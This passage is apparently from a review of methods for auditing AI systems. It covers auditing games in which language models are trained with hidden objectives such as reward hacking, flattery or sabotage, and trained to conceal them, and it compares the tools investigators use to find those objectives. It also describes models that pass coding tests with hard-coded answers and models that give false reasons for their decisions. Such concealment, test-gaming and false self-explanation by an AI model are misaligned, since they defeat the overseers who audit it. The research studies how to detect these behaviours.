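The first half of that argument seems too strong. In the Ms. Pac-Man survey, people did best with a video, which a language model that works through text commands may hardly be able to use. The model may also receive a heat map as a long table of numbers instead of a picture. Methods like these could fail the filter and still be the best ones for people. Conversely, a language model can work through a decision tree with 769 nodes, which few people would finish.

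Results can also depend on which language model is used as the evaluator. When Kim and colleagues switched to a smaller model from the same family, FAX's score fell from 0.46 to 0.28, while the score for drafts without tests barely changed, from 0.17 to 0.16. FAX still scored highest, but its lead over the drafts shrank from 0.29 to 0.12. Because the lead depends so much on the evaluator, it is weak evidence of how much people would benefit, and Kim and colleagues say a study with people is still needed.

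Rachum and colleagues suggest interviewing about 12 people with programming experience and comparing their verdicts with the language model's. They would answer questions about the agent instead of repairing it, because their repairs would depend partly on how well they can program. A sample this small could reveal a large mismatch between the people's verdicts and the model's, but probably not a modest one.

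Coding agents now do part of the debugging that engineers used to do, and a developer who gives one a faulty policy needs to know which explanations help that agent. In such cases, EvalXRL would test the actual user of the explanations rather than a stand-in for a human.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In all these tests, somebody has already decided what the reader should look for. An auditor who has to approve an AI system may have no such guidance. Researchers imitate this situation with *auditing games*, in which one team trains a language model to have a secret objective or habit and other teams try to discover it. These games are much like goal-identification tests, except that the teams get no list of goals to choose from.

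Marks and colleagues played such a game with human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model's secret objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The model had also been trained to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. With only four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. More games with the same people wouldn't narrow the interval, because they now know the answer.

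Language models can play the game of Marks and colleagues repeatedly. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an investigator that could chat with the target model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. A single investigator solved the game 13% of the time and often got stuck on an early idea. Running many investigators at once and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

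Four independent attempts would have a 43% chance (1 − 0.87⁴) of including at least one right answer. The combined system therefore did about as well as four independent investigators with a perfect judge of their findings. Anthropic used this game while developing the investigator, so its success rates may be lower on a new game.

Success in finding one model's hidden objective could depend on some peculiarity of that model, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained models with 14 different behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain situations. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents that describe it, and used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing, which gave 56 models.

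The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten predictions about the target's hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each target model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set of tools.

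| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Writing the start of the target's reply | About 35% |
| The same, with a second model supplying many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Having the target continue raw text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Reports from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Pushing the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools worked mainly on models that had learned from documents. For models that had learned from conversations and had the more effective training against confessing, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

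Checking the answer key mattered here as well. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts for behaviour they hadn't intended and found that some models finished their own reply and then wrote the user's next message. An error in the training data had caused this, so they corrected it, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments. Before the correction, an investigator who reported this behaviour would have been right about the model but received no credit.

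### When a good tool doesn't help the investigator

Some of the tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them alone but didn't help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and describe several causes.

The investigator may not use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the investigator never used it. The second model helped by doing this work for the investigator.

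A tool can also produce false leads. Models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those. Reports from the other automated auditor had a similar effect. Investigators who read them questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of these investigators used their questions to pursue ideas from the reports.

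Good evidence may not lead investigators to the right idea. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only returned the answers the tests expected. A *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's activity into parts that people can label, showed activity connected with the input and output formats of programming problems. This was a strong hint, but the investigators asked the model general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

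A result from Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, helps to separate the quality of a tool from the skill of the reader. Suppose a reader has some examples D of a model's decisions and the model's own explanation V, and wants to predict its decision Y in a new case X. A tool adds the output W. If Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible reader, then

$$0 \;\le\; \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

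Here I measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond what the reader already knows. If I is 0.02 nats, the tool can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. The zero on the left means that extra information never hurts an ideal reader, who can always ignore it. When a tool lowers a success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, the loss must therefore come from how the investigator used it. The harm that Rachum and colleagues predict would also come from how readers use the method, so a more careful reader might still benefit from it.

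Zhong and colleagues also measured how much tools add when the model's own explanations are true, missing or false. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden decision tree that used between one and four of ten listed facts. A third of the models learned to give their true reasons, a third to give no reasons, and a third to give false reasons based on other facts. A language model saw ten decisions, sometimes with one kind of extra information, and wrote a rule. A second language model applied the rule to 90 new cases.

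| Extra information | True reasons | No reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

The 90% margins of error are about 2 points. Relevance patching, which traces how much each fact contributed to the decision, helped in all three cases. The model's own reasons helped most when they were true. When they were false, accuracy was slightly lower than with no extra information, though the difference is within the margin of error. An auditor usually doesn't know which case applies, which is a good reason to prefer a tool that helps in all three.

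Relevance patching might have looked like the best way to understand a model if the study had left out the models that gave true reasons. A behaviour-only control guards against the same mistake in studies of game agents.

### Open search and choosing from a list

The model that cheated on programming tasks shows how much a list of possible answers can change the result. If the investigator had seen the option "writes code that only passes the given tests", it could probably have connected the hint with the answer. When Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools alone, they similarly told a language model the hidden behaviour and asked whether each piece of tool output was strong evidence for it. Recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than thinking of the answer, and a goal-identification test with a list mostly measures recognition.

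*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit that was closer to choosing from a list. A person and an automated investigator examined five models. They identified the three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag the two harmless ones. Random verdicts would get all five right once in 32 attempts on average. But the saboteurs weren't trained to conceal what they were doing, so the success doesn't show that auditors would find a hidden objective.

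The percentages from the two kinds of test can't be compared directly. In the Ms. Pac-Man survey, people scored 53% with the video when making a single choice among four goals. The best investigators in AuditBench succeeded 58% of the time without a list to choose from, but they had ten tries. An investigator can use some of those tries to guess commonly suspected behaviours, such as flattery or too much agreement with the user, both of which are among the 14 behaviours. A control that made ten predictions without contacting the model would show how often such guesses succeed.

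Researchers could also combine the two tests to find out why an investigator fails. After recording its ten predictions, they could show it all 14 behaviours and have it choose one, which a random guess would get right 7% of the time. An investigator that failed to predict the behaviour but chose it correctly from the list had probably seen enough evidence and not thought of the right explanation. If it failed both tests, the tool probably hadn't provided enough evidence. The same procedure would work for a person or a language model investigating a game agent. AuditBench's ranking of tools wouldn't apply there, because the agent couldn't answer questions.
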